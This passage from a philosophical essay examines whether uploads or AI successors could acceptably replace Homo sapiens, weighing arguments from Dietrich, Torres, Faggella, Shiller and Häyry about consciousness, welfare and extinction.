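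People who agree to upload, expecting a digital humanity to flourish for a million years, have consented to changing humanity but not to its extinction. If the uploads feel nothing, or for some other reason don't continue humanity, the extinction wasn't universally voluntary, even though everyone volunteered to upload.

### Worthy successors

Humanity might also leave behind minds that are not copies of human brains. If the simulated children in the virtual-life case were conscious, they would be quite like ordinary descendants, since human parents had raised them. The AI partners in the companion case seem less suitable as successors, because companies designed them to hold the attention of users who no longer exist.

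Some people think the end of *Homo sapiens* would be acceptable, or even desirable, if we left the right machines behind. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich (2007) argues that evolution is responsible for much of our worst behavior, that education won't fix it, and that we are destroying other species. He proposes building machines that have our art, science and best moral principles without our vices, and then letting humanity die out.

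Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would lack any sense of wonder, and so any drive to create art or explore, because they would inherit a scientific worldview without having struggled for it. He replies that they would still face the great problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, which are puzzling enough to inspire wonder in anyone. This reply answers the objection reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why humans have to leave. Machines as wise and kind as he imagines could presumably help us behave better and share the planet with us.

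Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that views like this have become popular in Silicon Valley. For example, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella wants to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the resources people need might do more good supporting artificial beings with better lives. If so, he thinks, we should have artificial children and bring about our own extinction.

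On the total view, Shiller's argument is powerful. Suppose the resources that support one human life worth 50 points could support ten artificial lives worth 50 points each. Replacing people would then multiply total welfare by ten. Even if the artificial beings had only an 11% chance of being conscious, replacement would increase *expected* welfare, since 0.11 × 500 is 55, which is more than 50. But it would also mean accepting an 89% chance of a world in which nobody feels anything, which seems reckless. One could keep the total view and avoid this conclusion by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

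Torres objects to AI successors and also argues that nobody can upload their self. If you had two uploads, one could be in France and the other in China, or one could die while the other lived, but you can't be in two places at once or both alive and dead. This is a good reason to deny that both uploads are you. But Parfit could reply that having two such continuations might be as good as surviving. The objection also doesn't apply to AI successors, since nobody thinks they are us.

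Torres also complains that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction count posthuman successors as human. They wouldn't mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as the right machines replaced it. Torres calls this pro-extinctionism and thinks it misleads the public. Such people would be more honest if they said that they accept terminal extinction, but that doesn't show that terminal extinction would be bad.

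Torres's own equivalence view makes this difficult to show when the replacement is painless and voluntary. But Torres also has some sympathy for further-loss views, including one Torres calls "humanism", and these could support a stronger objection. A simpler objection to the people in Torres's examples is that a few technologists have no right to choose humanity's successor for everyone else, though this would not apply if everyone freely agreed.

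### Häyry on virtual humans without feelings

Matti Häyry, who defends voluntary extinction, thinks an upload would probably be a new individual, so creating one would be a kind of reproduction. He worries that this could bring another suffering being into existence. He suggests that a virtual continuation of humanity might be acceptable if the virtual humans felt nothing.

His support for this idea is very tentative. He would require strict specifications, doubts that anyone could guarantee a virtual life free of suffering, and asks why people would want to create virtual humans that felt nothing. He concludes that virtual continuation is not a form of antinatalism because it would bring new individuals into existence.

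Häyry might therefore accept virtual continuation only if the uploads or digital descendants aren't conscious, which is the outcome most people would find worst. He and Agar both have reason to be cautious when it is uncertain whether uploads are conscious, but they worry about opposite possibilities. If there is an 80% chance that uploads are conscious, Agar has a reason not to become one because of the 20% chance that they aren't, while Häyry has a reason not to create one because of the 80% chance that they are.

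### What successors could preserve

Whether a successor would be good enough depends on why humanity's survival matters. The table applies the main reasons for valuing that survival to three kinds of successor.

| Reason for valuing survival | Conscious uploads | Uploads without experiences | Conscious AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future welfare | Satisfied if their lives are good | Not satisfied on a hedonist view | Satisfied if their lives are good |
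| Art, science and moral thought | Satisfied | Works and discoveries, but nobody experiences them | Satisfied if they value these things |
| Unfinished projects | Satisfied | Some results, but perhaps no real understanding | Satisfied if they take up our projects |
| Someone to remember us | Satisfied | Only records | Satisfied if they care about us |
| New people who see the world afresh | Only if they have digital children | Not satisfied | Only if they create new minds |
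| *Homo sapiens* itself | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

Conscious uploads would satisfy nearly all of these reasons, at least if they kept their interest in human life. This makes uploading much less worrying than the other cases for people who care mainly about future welfare or culture. The claims of the dead would also be easier to meet, since someone who made sacrifices for her great-grandchildren might be happy for them to live in a computer.

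Culture would probably lose much of its value if only unfeeling uploads carried it on. They could perform a symphony perfectly without anyone hearing it. Torres describes the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that extinction would cause a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would remember them. Unfeeling uploads could store every detail of our lives, but, as in a library with no readers, nobody would be there to remember us.

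AI successors might have wonderful lives and no interest in ours. In Knutzen's relay race, a successor that had learned from us and wanted to continue our work would be more like the next runner, while successors that built a better science of their own might be more like another team.

Frick's argument could support either side on whether conscious successors could adequately replace humans. If humanity is valuable because of language, reason, art and morality, uploads or AIs that had all of these might preserve what matters. But someone who wants the white rhino to survive wouldn't accept a robot that did everything a rhino does, and people may value *Homo sapiens* in the same way, in which case they would accept only biological humans.

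But the species needs at most about 40,000 people to survive, and they would use about 0.0005% of the resources that 8.2 billion people would use at the same standard of living. Even if Shiller is right that artificial beings would make better use of nearly everything we have, keeping *Homo sapiens* alive would take almost none of those resources.
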